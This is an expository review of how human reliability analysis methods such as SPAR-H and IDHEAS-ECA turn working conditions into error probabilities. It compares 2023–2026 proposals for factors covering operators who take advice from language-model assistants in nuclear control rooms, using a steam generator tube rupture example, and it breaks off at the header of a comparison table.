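# Performance shaping factors proposed for generative-AI advice in human reliability analysis

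## How human reliability methods turn working conditions into error probabilities

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the errors people could make in a task and estimating their probability. The results usually feed into a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates a plant's accident risk from equipment and human failures. In this model, each possible failure by the crew to perform a required action is a human failure event. The analyst gives each event a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined context.

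A crew that would almost never misread a clear display on a quiet shift may well misread a cluttered one when several alarms are sounding. A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers the HEP, such as training, stress or interface quality. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, count about fifty HRA methods worldwide and add that many conventional ones lack a strong basis in data. Two methods developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA, show how analysts turn a described condition into a number.

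### A running case

In an example scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures in a pressurised water reactor, and radioactive water from the reactor circuit leaks into the steam side. An operator in the main control room has about fifteen minutes to recognise the rupture and identify the damaged steam generator, which the crew will then isolate. A dump valve on one of the steam lines has also stuck open, which makes the readings harder to interpret. The operator can type a question about the readings into a language-model assistant on a screen next to the panels and get a paragraph back.

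The case is hypothetical, but its time window and stuck valve come from very similar tube-rupture scenarios generated by a language model in *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025).

The human failure event is the operator's failure to identify the damaged steam generator in time. Its probability without the assistant is the unassisted human error probability (HEP), and its probability with the assistant is the assisted HEP. Good advice should make the assisted HEP lower than the unassisted HEP, but bad advice could make it higher. An analyst needs a way to estimate the direction and size of the difference.

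### SPAR-H

SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-HRA, is the simpler method. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) starts from an already identified human failure event and leads the analyst to an error probability in five steps. The numerical values come from the method's manual, NUREG/CR-6883, which Gertman and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 2005.

The analyst first decides whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis is defined broadly as all cognitive processing, including the bare decision to act. Its nominal HEP, the value before any adjustment, is 0.01. Action means carrying out what the operator has decided. Its nominal HEP is 0.001, based on error rates for simple manipulations such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Whaley and colleagues expect nearly every event to involve both, because crews rarely act without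 some thought. In the tube-rupture case the assistant affects diagnosis, so the relevant nominal HEP is 0.01.

Next the analyst rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a few levels, such as "poor", and each level has a multiplier that is applied to the HEP. Boring and Blackman, who traced the origins of these multipliers in 2007, describe the usual levels as nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with an enhanced level for some factors.

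Whaley and colleagues allow analysts to rate a factor as something other than nominal only when they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance in the case at hand. When the information is missing, the analyst marks the factor "insufficient information", which has the same multiplier as nominal, 1. This convention matters for new technology because an assistant about which nobody has any evidence leaves the HEP unchanged, and a reader of the final number cannot tell whether analysts found no effect or lacked evidence.

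The third step is the multiplication. For diagnosis, the complexity factor has the levels obvious (0.1), nominal (1), moderately complex (2) and highly complex (5). The interface factor has the levels good (0.5), nominal (1), poor (10) and missing or misleading (50). Suppose that the stuck valve makes the diagnosis moderately complex and that the radiation readings sit on a badly arranged display. With the other six factors nominal, the diagnosis part comes to

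0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2

and a nominal action part adds 0.001, for a total of 0.201. Two adverse conditions have taken the operator from one failure in a hundred diagnoses to one in five.

Plain multiplication can push a probability past 1, so the manual prescribes a correction when three or more factors are negative, meaning that their multipliers exceed 1. With N for the nominal HEP and M for the product of all the multipliers, the analyst then calculates

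HEP = (N × M) / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

If the operator is also under high stress, which has a multiplier of 2, M rises to 40. The plain product would be 0.4, and the corrected diagnosis HEP is 0.4 / 1.39, or about 0.29. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by M instead of the probability, so the probability stays below 1 however large M becomes.

Because the correction applies only from three negative ratings, the estimated error probability can fall when the operator's situation gets worse. A misleading interface and a moderately complex diagnosis give 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1, or certain failure. Adding high stress raises M to 200 but triggers the correction, and the HEP drops to about 0.67. Anyone adding a ninth factor for AI advice to SPAR-H has to account for this, since one more negative rating can trigger the correction.

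The two remaining steps account for dependency and set a minimum HEP. Dependency is the change in the probability of one error due to an earlier error or a shared cause. For example, a crew that has misdiagnosed a fault may be more likely to misjudge the next alarm. The minimum value prevents a series of favourable ratings from reducing the HEP to a level no person could achieve.

### IDHEAS-ECA

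The second method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA), takes longer to apply. The NRC described it in a 2022 manual, NUREG-2256. The method starts from a model of how people think, which is based on the NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), a review of thousands of papers and reports. The review sorted human tasks into five macrocognitive functions, the broad mental operations that a task demands. IDHEAS-ECA kept this scheme but narrowed the fifth function from teamwork in general to coordination between separate teams.

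A cognitive failure mode is the failure of a function. It describes how the thinking or acting goes wrong, not the conditions that make the failure likely. There are five failure modes, one for each function.

| Function | What it covers | Base factors that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues, gathering information | Scenario familiarity, task complexity |
| Understanding | Combining information into a picture of the situation | Scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, task complexity |
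| Decision-making | Choosing or adapting a strategy, judging options | Scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, task complexity |
| Action execution | Carrying out the decision on the plant | Scenario familiarity, task complexity |
| Interteam coordination | Joint work between separate teams | Task complexity |

Before calculating anything, the analyst writes a narrative and a timeline of the scenario, defines the human failure event and breaks it into as few critical tasks as possible, meaning tasks whose failure would bring about the event. The analyst then decides which functions each task needs. Each function assumes that the earlier ones succeeded, so a failure of understanding means the operator had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. In the running case the first two functions matter most, because the operator has to notice the radiation readings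 and then combine them with pressures and levels to reach a diagnosis. Discussion among the control room crew is treated as part of the other functions, not as interteam coordination.

IDHEAS represents working conditions with twenty performance influencing factors, its name for performance shaping factors. Five concern the environment (such as noise and visibility), three the plant's systems, five the personnel and seven the task. Each factor has a set of attributes, which are specific, assessable ways in which the factor makes error more likely. For example, one attribute of the human-system interface concerns how well the indicators stand out. Some attributes are either present or absent, while others have a scale from 1 to 10, and the NRC's software interpolates between benchmark values.

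Three of the twenty are base factors: scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity. Their attributes set a starting probability for each failure mode, in place of SPAR-H's fixed 0.01 and 0.001. With one base HEP for each factor, the formula is

P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(information)) × (1 − P(familiarity)) × (1 − P(complexity))

The other seventeen factors modify this value through weights. A weight w is the human error rate with the attribute present, divided by the error rate when the attribute has no impact. For a failure mode with n such attributes,

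P(failure mode) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₙ − 1)] / Re

Re is a recovery factor for cases in which the crew has a real chance of catching the error in time. It defaults to 1. The manual gives no other reference values, and analysts have to justify any others they use.

This calculation for the tube rupture uses made-up inputs. The three base HEPs for understanding are 0.01 for information, 0.005 for familiarity and 0.01 for complexity, so P(base) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99, or about 0.025. A poor display has a weight of 3 and a weakness in work processes has a weight of 1.2. The bracket is therefore 1 + 2 + 0.2 = 3.2, and the probability of a failure of understanding is about 0.079.

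Suppose detection fails with probability 0.005. The analyst combines the failure modes, and then the critical tasks if there are several, in the same way as the base HEPs, by multiplying the chances of success. Here the result, which the manual calls Pc, is 1 − (1 − 0.079) × (1 − 0.005), or roughly 0.084. There remains the possibility that the operator does everything right but too slowly. The manual gives that a separate probability, Pt, from the overlap between the distribution of the time available and the distribution of the time required. The overall HEP is

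P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

With a Pt of 0.02, it would be about 0.10. The inputs are invented, so comparing this value with the 0.2 from SPAR-H is pointless, but comparing the two structures is useful.

SPAR-H multiplies its factors, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of its weights. Two conditions with values of 10 and 2 raise the HEP twentyfold in SPAR-H and elevenfold in IDHEAS-ECA. A multiplier for poorly explained AI advice, for example, therefore cannot be transferred directly from one method to the other. The NRC concedes that a linear sum may poorly estimate the joint effect of interrelated factors. In a separate NRC project, researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of HRA methods to evaluate the technical basis for adding the effects and for dividing factors into base and modifying ones.

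The methods also treat good conditions differently. SPAR-H has multipliers below 1, which lower the error probability. In IDHEAS-ECA, every factor starts at "no impact" and can only get worse, so a helpful condition counts by removing or easing an attribute that would otherwise apply. For example, scenario-specific training can cancel the attribute for an unfamiliar scenario. Analysts would have to credit a helpful AI assistant in the same way, or possibly through the recovery factor.

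### What a complete factor consists of

An analyst can use a factor in either method only if it has a definition, levels that people can tell apart, a multiplier for each level, a rule against double counting, and data. SPAR-H's available time is a good example because Whaley and colleagues discuss it at length.

The factor covers only the time available relative to the time the task requires, so twenty minutes may be ample for one diagnosis and far too short for another. Analysts count the feeling of being rushed under stress instead. Without such boundaries, two analysts could use the same word for different conditions without noticing.

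The levels depend on the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. A negative margin is inadequate time, a margin of zero is barely adequate, and a small positive margin is nominal. Extra time is a larger margin that is still less than the time required, and expansive time is a margin greater than the time required. Whaley and colleagues admit that analysts cannot sharply separate the upper three levels, even though time is measurable. For a diagnosis, the manual also requires more than 30 minutes to be available before analysts can choose extra time. Because the multiplier for extra time is 0.1, a difference of a couple of minutes in an estimate could change the HEP tenfold. Whaley and colleagues therefore tell analysts to stay at nominal when the estimate falls between 25 and 30 minutes. Analysts will find it harder to agree on levels for a factor such as "quality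 of explanation", which can't be measured in minutes.

Even careful analysts can double-count a problem, because one working condition can cause another. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst may penalise complexity and then penalise available time for the same reason. Under SPAR-H, analysts identify the primary driver and penalise only that, unless each factor impairs performance in its own right. The driver is time if the operator's main problem is having five minutes to act, and complexity if it is several simultaneous malfunctions with contradictory indications.

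In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst assesses the base factors first and does not count the same difficulty again under later factors. The manual gives the example of a procedure that leaves the operator to choose among several strategies. This fits both a task complexity attribute ("multiple alternative strategies") and a procedures attribute ("requires judgment"), but the analyst should select only the task complexity attribute.

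Most factors, including official ones, are weakest in their supporting data. Empirical anchoring means a link from a factor's levels and multipliers to measured human performance. In SPAR-H the link is indirect, since most of the multipliers come from THERP, an older HRA method. IDHEAS-ECA includes the link in its definition of a weight, which is the ratio of two error rates that should both have been measured. Xing and colleagues gathered the evidence from sources including plant operations, simulators, laboratory experiments and expert judgment, and presented it in 27 tables, 20 of them on the effects of individual factors.

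For many attributes, particularly in work processes and teamwork, the NRC staff found studies that showed effects on workload or situational awareness but none that measured error rates. They gave those attributes a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 until data become available, and they acknowledge in the manual that the real effect could be smaller or larger. A weight of 1.2 raises an HEP of 0.01 to 0.012, which is a smaller change than the uncertainty in almost any HRA result, so the weight does little more than record that the condition exists.

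Because the regulator's own method contains attributes whose multipliers nobody has measured, it would be unfair to reject a proposed AI factor merely for lacking a measured multiplier. But some of the five parts are harder to do without than others. A factor with clear levels but no data can be given a provisional weight, and an analyst can test how much the result depends on that weight. If the levels are missing, there is nothing to assign a weight to, and later experiments could not fill the gap because nobody would know which conditions to compare.

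### What is new about generative advice

Control rooms have had automated aids for decades. An alarm, for example, comes on when a pressure crosses a set value, and its designers can list every message it will display. Analysts can count how often such an aid misses a fault or reports a false one. They also know in advance which cue the operator will see. IDHEAS-ECA depends on that knowledge because the definition of a human failure event includes the cues for the action and their timing.

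A language-model assistant offers no such list. Its output is free text, and the operator may ask it questions that no designer or analyst listed in advance. In the tube-rupture case, one operator might ask which steam generator is leaking, and another might ask whether the stuck valve alone could explain the readings. The two replies could differ in content and emphasis, and either could mix correct and incorrect statements. Someone has to define what counts as an error in such a reply before anyone can state an error rate for the advice.

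The text can also be fluent and wrong. Hildebrandt and Arigi give a nuclear example, although their intended user was an HRA analyst, not an operator. They had Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, write two tube-rupture scenarios and then analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA, without any plant documents. Two experts on the method reviewed the analysis.

The scenarios were technically coherent and the analysis looked professional, but the model had left out the scenario narrative, the timeline and the task analysis. It had also drawn conclusions about "dominant failure modes" before calculating any probabilities. The reviewers counted its name for the fifth function, "teamwork", as a mistake. That name is correct in the NRC's 2016 review, so it was wrong only for the method in use. Hildebrandt and Arigi also point out that the scenarios' setpoints for safety injection (1,865 psig) and steam line isolation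 (585 psig) may not belong to the same plant design.

One test of one model does not show how often current systems make such mistakes, and a model given the plant's own documents would probably make fewer. The test matters for HRA because of the kind of mistake it found. A setpoint from another plant looks just like the right one, and an operator with fifteen minutes would find little in the reply to suggest an error.

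Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust in the advice matches how often the advice is right. Both concepts come from automation research and predate language models. They are harder to apply to free text because an assistant may be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another, and the operator may not know which kind they are dealing with.

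Typing a question to the assistant, reading the reply and checking it against the panels also lengthen the time required, and would raise Pt even if every reply were correct. According to the NRC manual, analysts should bear in mind that computerised interfaces and supporting systems add work for personnel. Dependency can also arise if the assistant draws on the same faulty instrument as the operator. Its agreement with a wrong diagnosis is then not an independent check, and an analyst who credited the assistant with catching the operator's error would be counting the same evidence twice.

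## The published proposals from 2023 to 2026

Proposals for AI-related factors come from chemical processing, nuclear power, driving and aviation, and most of them concern older kinds of automation than the assistant in the tube-rupture case. Only Michael Hildebrandt wrote specifically about operators who take advice from a language model. Each proposal can be checked against the five parts of a complete factor: a definition, levels, multipliers, a rule against double counting, and data. Studies in which a language model performs or supports the analyst's work are separate from these proposals. Examples are *KRAIL* (2024), the tube-rupture test, and *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (2026).

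### From process control to trust in automation, 2023 and 2024

The earliest proposal, Wen's *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), uses "AI" for equipment that most people would call automation. It borrows a definition from international standards, under which AI is an engineered system that can acquire, process and apply knowledge and skills. That definition covers a chemical plant's basic control system, alarms and emergency shutdown. Wen also describes controllers based on machine learning and systems that collaborate with people, but leaves both out of the calculation because they were still at the trial stage. A language-model assistant comes closest to the collaborative systems.

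The calculation combines equipment failures and human errors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. To model the human errors, Wen chose 15 of the 20 IDHEAS factors and gave each a range of error probabilities from IDHEAS-DATA. The range is 0.03 to 0.15 for system transparency and 0.036 to 0.045 for training. These are error probabilities, not multipliers, so an analyst could not use them directly in SPAR-H or as weights in IDHEAS-ECA. One of the five omitted factors is "multitasking, interruptions and distractions", which a chat window could easily make worse.

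Experts judge how the factors combine. In the only combination table Wen prints, the error probability is 0.021 for noise alone, 0.1 for heat alone, and 1 (certain failure) for the two together. If they acted independently, the combined error probability would be about 0.12.

Wen applied the network to a published design for a gas-liquid separator. The estimated accident probability was about 8 in a million with all inputs at their lower limits and 110 in a million with all at their upper limits. A simpler method, which multiplies the failure probabilities of four safeguards as if they were independent, gave 0.1 in a million. The two calculations also use different inputs, so the gap does not measure how much the links between human and equipment failures contribute. Wen accepts that such imprecise ranges are suitable only for comparing cases.

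Every human factor in the network already existed, so Wen supplies none of the five parts for a factor specific to AI. Relying on existing factors is defensible. An NRC paper on digital instrumentation and control, *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, presents IDHEAS-ECA as technology-neutral, with factors broad enough to cover new digital interfaces.

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, are less satisfied with the existing factors. Boring is one of the two researchers who traced the origins of the SPAR-H multipliers. The paper uses the European aviation regulator's definition of AI, which covers technology that generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. This includes language models, although the paper discusses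 AI assistance in general. Its argument draws on the authors' experience and on interviews from a research project on risk regulation. The argument applies to any static method, meaning one that analyses a fixed scenario in advance.

They accept that an analyst could rate an AI system under existing factors, but point out that the developers of those factors did not set the values with AI in mind. If the field keeps static methods, the ideal solution would be new task types and context factors for AI. They name no such factors, so they supply none of the five parts.

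Their concerns still matter for anyone writing the missing factors. An analysis of an AI system's behaviour can soon go out of date if the system keeps learning. A plant could prevent this by fixing the model version, but the way operators use it would still change. Skogstad and colleagues describe staff who come to rely on a good system, check it less, and eventually fail to notice when they should take control. An analyst who rated trust only once, when the system was new, would miss this change. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that dynamic methods, which simulate how a scenario develops, may work better than adding another factor.

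In *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), went further and named candidate factors. Their subject is automation in digital nuclear control rooms, not generative AI. A typical example is a computerised procedure system that checks plant conditions and may carry out some steps itself. They propose that HRA methods account for the level of automation, its transparency and the operator's trust in it. They would also like to include situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

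Cheng and colleagues mainly compare their work with Phoenix, an HRA method that Mosleh helped to develop. Phoenix has a performance influencing factor for the team's confidence in its information, which covers trust only indirectly. Cheng and colleagues found little research on trust in control room automation, so they looked to studies of automated vehicles and autonomous ships.

Two of their candidate factors, level of automation and transparency, have something like levels. For level of automation, they reproduce a ten-step scale that Sheridan and colleagues published in 1978, which runs from the computer offering no help to the computer acting alone and ignoring the human. Transparency has three loose grades (minimal, moderate and high). They define trust but don't grade it.

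The assistant in the tube-rupture case would be near step 4, where the computer suggests one option and leaves the rest to the human. The vehicle and ship studies found that people fail to take over control more often when automation does more of the work. An analyst can apply that finding here only to a limited extent, because the tube-rupture operator never hands over control.

Cheng and colleagues supply definitions and, for two of the three main factors, levels. They leave multipliers and methods of measurement to further research. They also give no rule against double counting, which is a particular risk here because they describe the factors as links in a causal chain. The level of automation and its transparency affect trust and situation awareness, which in turn affect the chance of an error. An analyst who gave every link its own multiplier could count the effect of one badly designed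 display three or four times in the HEP. Most of the experiments they review concern trust, awareness, workload and response times, and they do not convert any of the results into error probabilities.

### Factors for the machine, 2025

Ramos and Mosleh also contributed to a proposal on driverless passenger vehicles. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) consider remote operators who oversee a fleet from a control room and help when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle. The vehicles drive without human intervention within defined conditions, such as certain roads and weather.

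One proposal starts from IDAC, a model of how crew members gather information, decide and act. It treats the operator and the driving system as a team and gives both performance shaping factors. Many of the human factors have a rough counterpart in the machine. For example, an operator's fatigue corresponds to a worn sensor or a shortage of computing power.

Two factors are new. System maturity covers the data the system has encountered, its test results and the range of conditions it is certified for. Resource availability covers limits on the system's energy, memory and processing, and the condition of its sensors. Correa-Jullian and colleagues first list resource availability among the system's internal conditions, but later also use it for the information load and time pressure that a situation puts on the system. An overloaded computer fits both descriptions, and they give no rule for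 choosing between them.

It is also unclear how either factor would enter an operator's HEP. In the tube-rupture case, the assistant's maturity would help an analyst estimate how often its advice is right, but the operator might still reject good advice or catch bad advice. Both factors therefore belong in a model of the machine's errors, and the analyst would need a second model for the operator's response.

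The closest thing to AI advice in the study is an optional advisory system for the remote operator, which appears in a diagram but has no factors of its own. The authors provide only definitions for the five parts. They acknowledge that validation will be difficult because few projects collect data on remote supervision.

### The 2026 proposal for language models

In 2026, Michael Hildebrandt of the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway wrote six reports on AI agents in nuclear plant operations, which the Nuclear AI Wiki summarises. They cover how language models work, arrangements of several AI agents, regulation, nine control room scenarios, HRA, and how to build and test prototypes.

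The HRA part, *Report 5*, extends SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA. ATHEANA is an older NRC method in which analysts look for error-forcing contexts, situations that push a competent crew towards the wrong action. Bad AI advice can create such a context by making the wrong action look right. The wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the operator's thinking could fail, and then SPAR-H to calculate an HEP.

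*Report 5* lists four new factors: the reliability of the AI system, the calibration of the operator's trust, the quality of communication between AI and operator, and the correctness of the recommendation. Elsewhere in the wiki, *Performance Shaping Factors* lists the recommendation's specificity as the fourth factor instead of its correctness. The two properties differ because advice can name an exact steam generator and still be wrong. The extension in *SPAR-H* adds multipliers only for reliability and trust calibration.

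*PSA Integration*, the wiki's page on plant risk models, adds an "automation bias" factor, which it defines as the probability that the operator follows advice without checking it. But *IDHEAS-ECA* treats automation bias as a cognitive failure mode and the AI's unreliability as a condition that makes this failure more likely. An analyst who used both pages could enter automation bias once as a failure and again as a cause of that failure.

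The proposed event tree creates a similar problem. An event tree is a diagram that branches at each point where a system or person can succeed or fail. Hildebrandt adds one branch for whether the advice is correct and another for whether the operator follows it, which gives four paths:

- The advice is correct and the operator follows it, which leads to success.
- The advice is correct and the operator overrides it, which may be an error.
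- The advice is wrong and the operator follows it, which may be an error.
- The advice is wrong and the operator overrides it, which leads to success.

The probability on the first branch is the AI's reliability for that kind of task. An analyst who uses it there should not also multiply the operator's HEP by a reliability factor, but the wiki has no rule against counting reliability twice.

Dependency is another difficulty. SPAR-H has five levels of dependency between one human action and the next. With an AI assistant, the chance of an error depends on whether the previous action was right, whether the advice was right and how the operator responded to it. Hildebrandt regards this as a structural limit of SPAR-H that new multipliers cannot fix.

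He considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest method to extend, partly because its "teamwork" function already covers interaction between crew members. That reason is weak because the corresponding function in the current NRC manual, the fifth, does not cover work within a single crew. His other reason, that the method clearly separates failure modes from the conditions that contribute to them, still holds.

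The numbers in *Report 5* are illustrative. According to the wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* page, no data existed as of April 2026 on error rates for operators using language-model advice in nuclear work. Hildebrandt's preliminary sensitivity analysis found that AI reliability and automation bias contributed most of the uncertainty in the risk results. Such a ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. It can help researchers decide what to measure first, but it is not evidence about how operators behave.

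In the meantime, he recommends a bounding approach, in which the analyst assumes pessimistic values for reliability and automation bias and checks whether the assistant still reduces risk. An analyst could do this today, but would have to justify the pessimistic values without data.

This is the only proposal that addresses the situation in the tube-rupture case, but of the five parts it supplies just the definitions, which are brief. The wiki describes no levels for the new factors, and the values are illustrative, so they cannot be used as multipliers in a real assessment.

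### Other work from 2026

Research on digital control rooms without AI advice has moved closer to measuring error rates. In *UCLA and J-NRA Collaboration Phoenix Project 2025*, Mosleh and Cheng (2026) carried out a trial analysis of error probabilities for digital control panels for Japan's nuclear regulator, but the report is not available for distribution. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) tested four interface factors in an experiment. Participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks (4.25%).

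The researchers sorted the errors by type and linked the types to their factors, counting wrong clicks, for example, as evidence of a confusing layout. They regard this as validating their four factors. But three click errors and three recording errors are too few to support a separate multiplier for each factor. A multiplier also requires a comparison with the same task under better conditions. Even so, none of the proposals for AI factors includes an experiment like this one.

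In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (2026), Jafarli and Al-Douri apply Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, and present the study as a demonstration of HRA for collaboration between people and AI. The system they treat as AI is MCAS, flight control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. MCAS gave the pilots no advice, and they had no training on it.

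The authors divided the correct response into five tasks, such as disengaging the autopilot and trimming the aircraft by hand. In these tasks they found seven of the crew failure modes in an extended version of Phoenix, with 13 occurrences in total. Nine were failures of action, three of decision and one of information gathering. They then linked the failure modes to existing performance influencing factors in a Bayesian network, using base probabilities and multipliers that Levine published in 2025. In one example, high stress and reduced attention nearly triple the probability of an incorrect operation, from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

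The crew successfully completed two of the steps with the lowest calculated error probabilities, a result the authors consider reasonable. But they had chosen the failure modes and conditions from the accident reports, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method could have predicted the crash. Skogstad and colleagues similarly write that including AI in a retrospective analysis is much easier because the analyst already knows how every system behaved.

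Jafarli and Al-Douri handle one overlap well. Phoenix has factors for the availability and quality of tools, but a pilot's tools are mostly controls and screens, so Jafarli and Al-Douri count them only under the human-system interface. They propose no factor for AI and leave the definition of AI failure modes to future work, so they supply none of the five parts of an AI-specific factor.

Two other papers from the same 2026 conference address related questions. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, looks for a basis for analysing the safety of human-AI teams in the nuclear industry. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, treats automation bias as a risk among experts who use AI for safety and regulatory work, citing evidence from aviation, medicine and nuclear power that experts verify less when they have highly accurate automated help. This evidence supports the concern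 about operators, but Stein writes about the people who assess a plant's safety and does not define automation bias as an operator factor with levels.

### Comparison

The table covers the six main proposals. None extends CREAM, HEART or Petro-HRA, three other HRA methods that Skogstad and colleagues discuss. The table includes borrowed values, but they do not count as multipliers for AI advice.

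| Source | Method and kind of AI | Factors | Levels | Multipliers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen | IDHEAS factors in a Bayesian network; process control systems | 15 existing factors, none new | None for AI | None; borrowed ranges of error probabilities | General IDHEAS data and expert judgment |
| Skogstad and colleagues | Static HRA in general; AI that assists people | New factors recommended, none named | None | None | None |
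| Cheng and colleagues | HRA in general, with Phoenix as an example; control room automation | Level of automation, transparency, trust | Ten steps for automation, three loose grades for transparency, none for trust | None | Earlier automation studies, not converted into HEPs |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | IDAC; automated driving | System maturity, resource availability | None | None | None |
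| *Report 5* | SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA; language-model advice | AI reliability, trust calibration, communication quality, recommendation correctness | None in the wiki | Illustrative values only | None |
| Jafarli and Al-Douri | Phoenix; automatic flight control | Existing factors, none new | None for AI; borrowed nominal and degraded states | None for AI; borrowed from Levine | One accident, analysed afterwards |

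## How far existing factors and failure modes cover AI advice

Wen, and later Jafarli and Al-Douri, kept the factors of an existing method and added none for AI. An analyst could do the same for a language-model assistant. The existing factors are familiar to HRA analysts and have published multipliers, and each added factor is another chance to count the same problem twice. Whether this approach works depends on how well the existing factors describe an operator who receives bad advice.

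### The argument for reuse

The SPAR-H manual puts the adequacy of computer software under the interface factor, and Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, has a similar rule. Skogstad and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI system could be rated under the interface factor. They also suggest complexity, or training if the concern is whether the operator can deal with the system. Their last option is teamwork, a factor found in Petro-HRA but not in SPAR-H. Skogstad and colleagues thought it would suit an AI system that analysts regard as more like a person than software, though in 2024 that idea still seemed to them like science fiction.

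HRA analysts still use values from THERP, which dates from 1983, in many industries and with equipment that did not exist then. This long use makes reusing them for AI advice practical, but Skogstad and colleagues' objection that nobody set the values with AI in mind still applies.

Bye, who works at the same Norwegian institute as Hildebrandt, also doubts that AI needs its own failure modes. He accepts that digital controls and automation can create new ones, but when asking whether AI adds any beyond those of automation, he answers "Maybe not", because he thinks the human's role towards the technology matters, not how engineers implemented it. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so he expects analysts can keep using them. Xing and colleagues similarly argue that the IDHEAS methods can extend to novel situations because the methods are human-centred.

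Bye's claim is narrow. Even if AI advice causes no new kind of failure, it could make an existing kind more or less likely, which is what a multiplier expresses. He also gives reasons to expect such a difference. He writes that engineers can to some extent check that other machine-learning systems give the same output for the same input, whereas language models can hallucinate, or produce false statements. Answering correctly 94% of the time might be good enough in some applications, but nuclear process control needs failure rates orders of magnitude lower.

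Bye leaves open whether a language model should give operators a final diagnosis or only possible causes to explore. In the tube-rupture case, an operator given a final diagnosis has to accept or reject it, while one given three possible causes still has to make the diagnosis. Because these are different roles, Bye's criterion implies that the ways the operator can fail may depend on how designers set up the assistant, even if the underlying model is the same.

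### Rating wrong advice in SPAR-H

Suppose the assistant names the wrong steam generator. The panels are well arranged and their readings are correct, but the stuck valve makes the diagnosis moderately complex (a multiplier of 2). All other factors are nominal. Without the assistant, the diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

The interface level that seems to fit the wrong reply is "missing or misleading", with a multiplier of 50:

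0.01 × 2 × 50 = 1

A correct and clear reply might be rated "good", with a multiplier of 0.5, for an HEP of 0.01. Under the published values, wrong advice makes failure certain.

Certain failure is hard to believe, because the radiation readings are still on the panels and at least some operators would check them before acting on the reply. But SPAR-H has a single interface rating for everything the operator sees, so the analyst cannot record that the panels are right and the assistant is wrong. Rating the interface "poor" would give a more plausible failure probability of 0.2, but that level describes a badly designed interface, and a wrong reply can be easy to read.

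The analyst also has to know that the reply is wrong. In an assessment before any accident, the reply could be right or wrong, and none of SPAR-H's five steps weights a level by the chance that it applies.

The choice of factor also has a large effect. An analyst who followed the suggestion to rate AI under complexity could call the diagnosis "highly complex" (a multiplier of 5) and leave the interface nominal. The HEP would then be 0.05 instead of 1, a twentyfold difference for the same reply and the same operator. Skogstad and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the factors. The usual SPAR-H advice is to penalise the primary driver, but the driver here is the advice itself, which is not one of the eight factors.

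### Rating wrong advice in IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA has a closer match. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the base factor for information availability and reliability has four grades of unreliable information. They have the same base HEPs for understanding and for decision-making:

- 0.01 if, for example, personnel know that a source could be temporarily unreliable
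- 0.05 if the source could be unreliable and personnel probably recognise this, or if key information conflicts
- 0.1 if key information is highly uncertain
- 0.3 if key information is misleading or inaccurate

The last grade fits the wrong reply well, because it concerns the information and not the screen that displays it. The stuck valve fits a task complexity attribute, "conflicting information, cues, or symptoms", with a base HEP of 0.1 for understanding. If crews train often for tube ruptures, scenario familiarity has no impact. The probability of a failure of understanding is then

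1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.37

If the operator suspects that the assistant may be wrong, the analyst could choose the 0.05 grade, which lowers the result to about 0.15. The two lowest grades depend partly on whether personnel recognise that a source may be unreliable, so this factor already includes a rough measure of trust. However, the grades do not separate the operator's belief from the reply's accuracy. If a reply is wrong and the operator suspects so, both 0.05 and 0.3 apply and the analyst has to pick one.

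If a correct reply explains the effect of the stuck valve, the analyst might argue that the symptoms no longer conflict, and remove that attribute. The HEP for understanding would then fall from 0.1 to 0.001, the lowest value the NRC allows for this function. The table compares these results with those from SPAR-H. The ratings are invented for the example. The values attached to them are published, but they do not come from studies of AI advice.

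| Situation | SPAR-H diagnosis HEP | IDHEAS-ECA probability of failed understanding |
|---|---|---|
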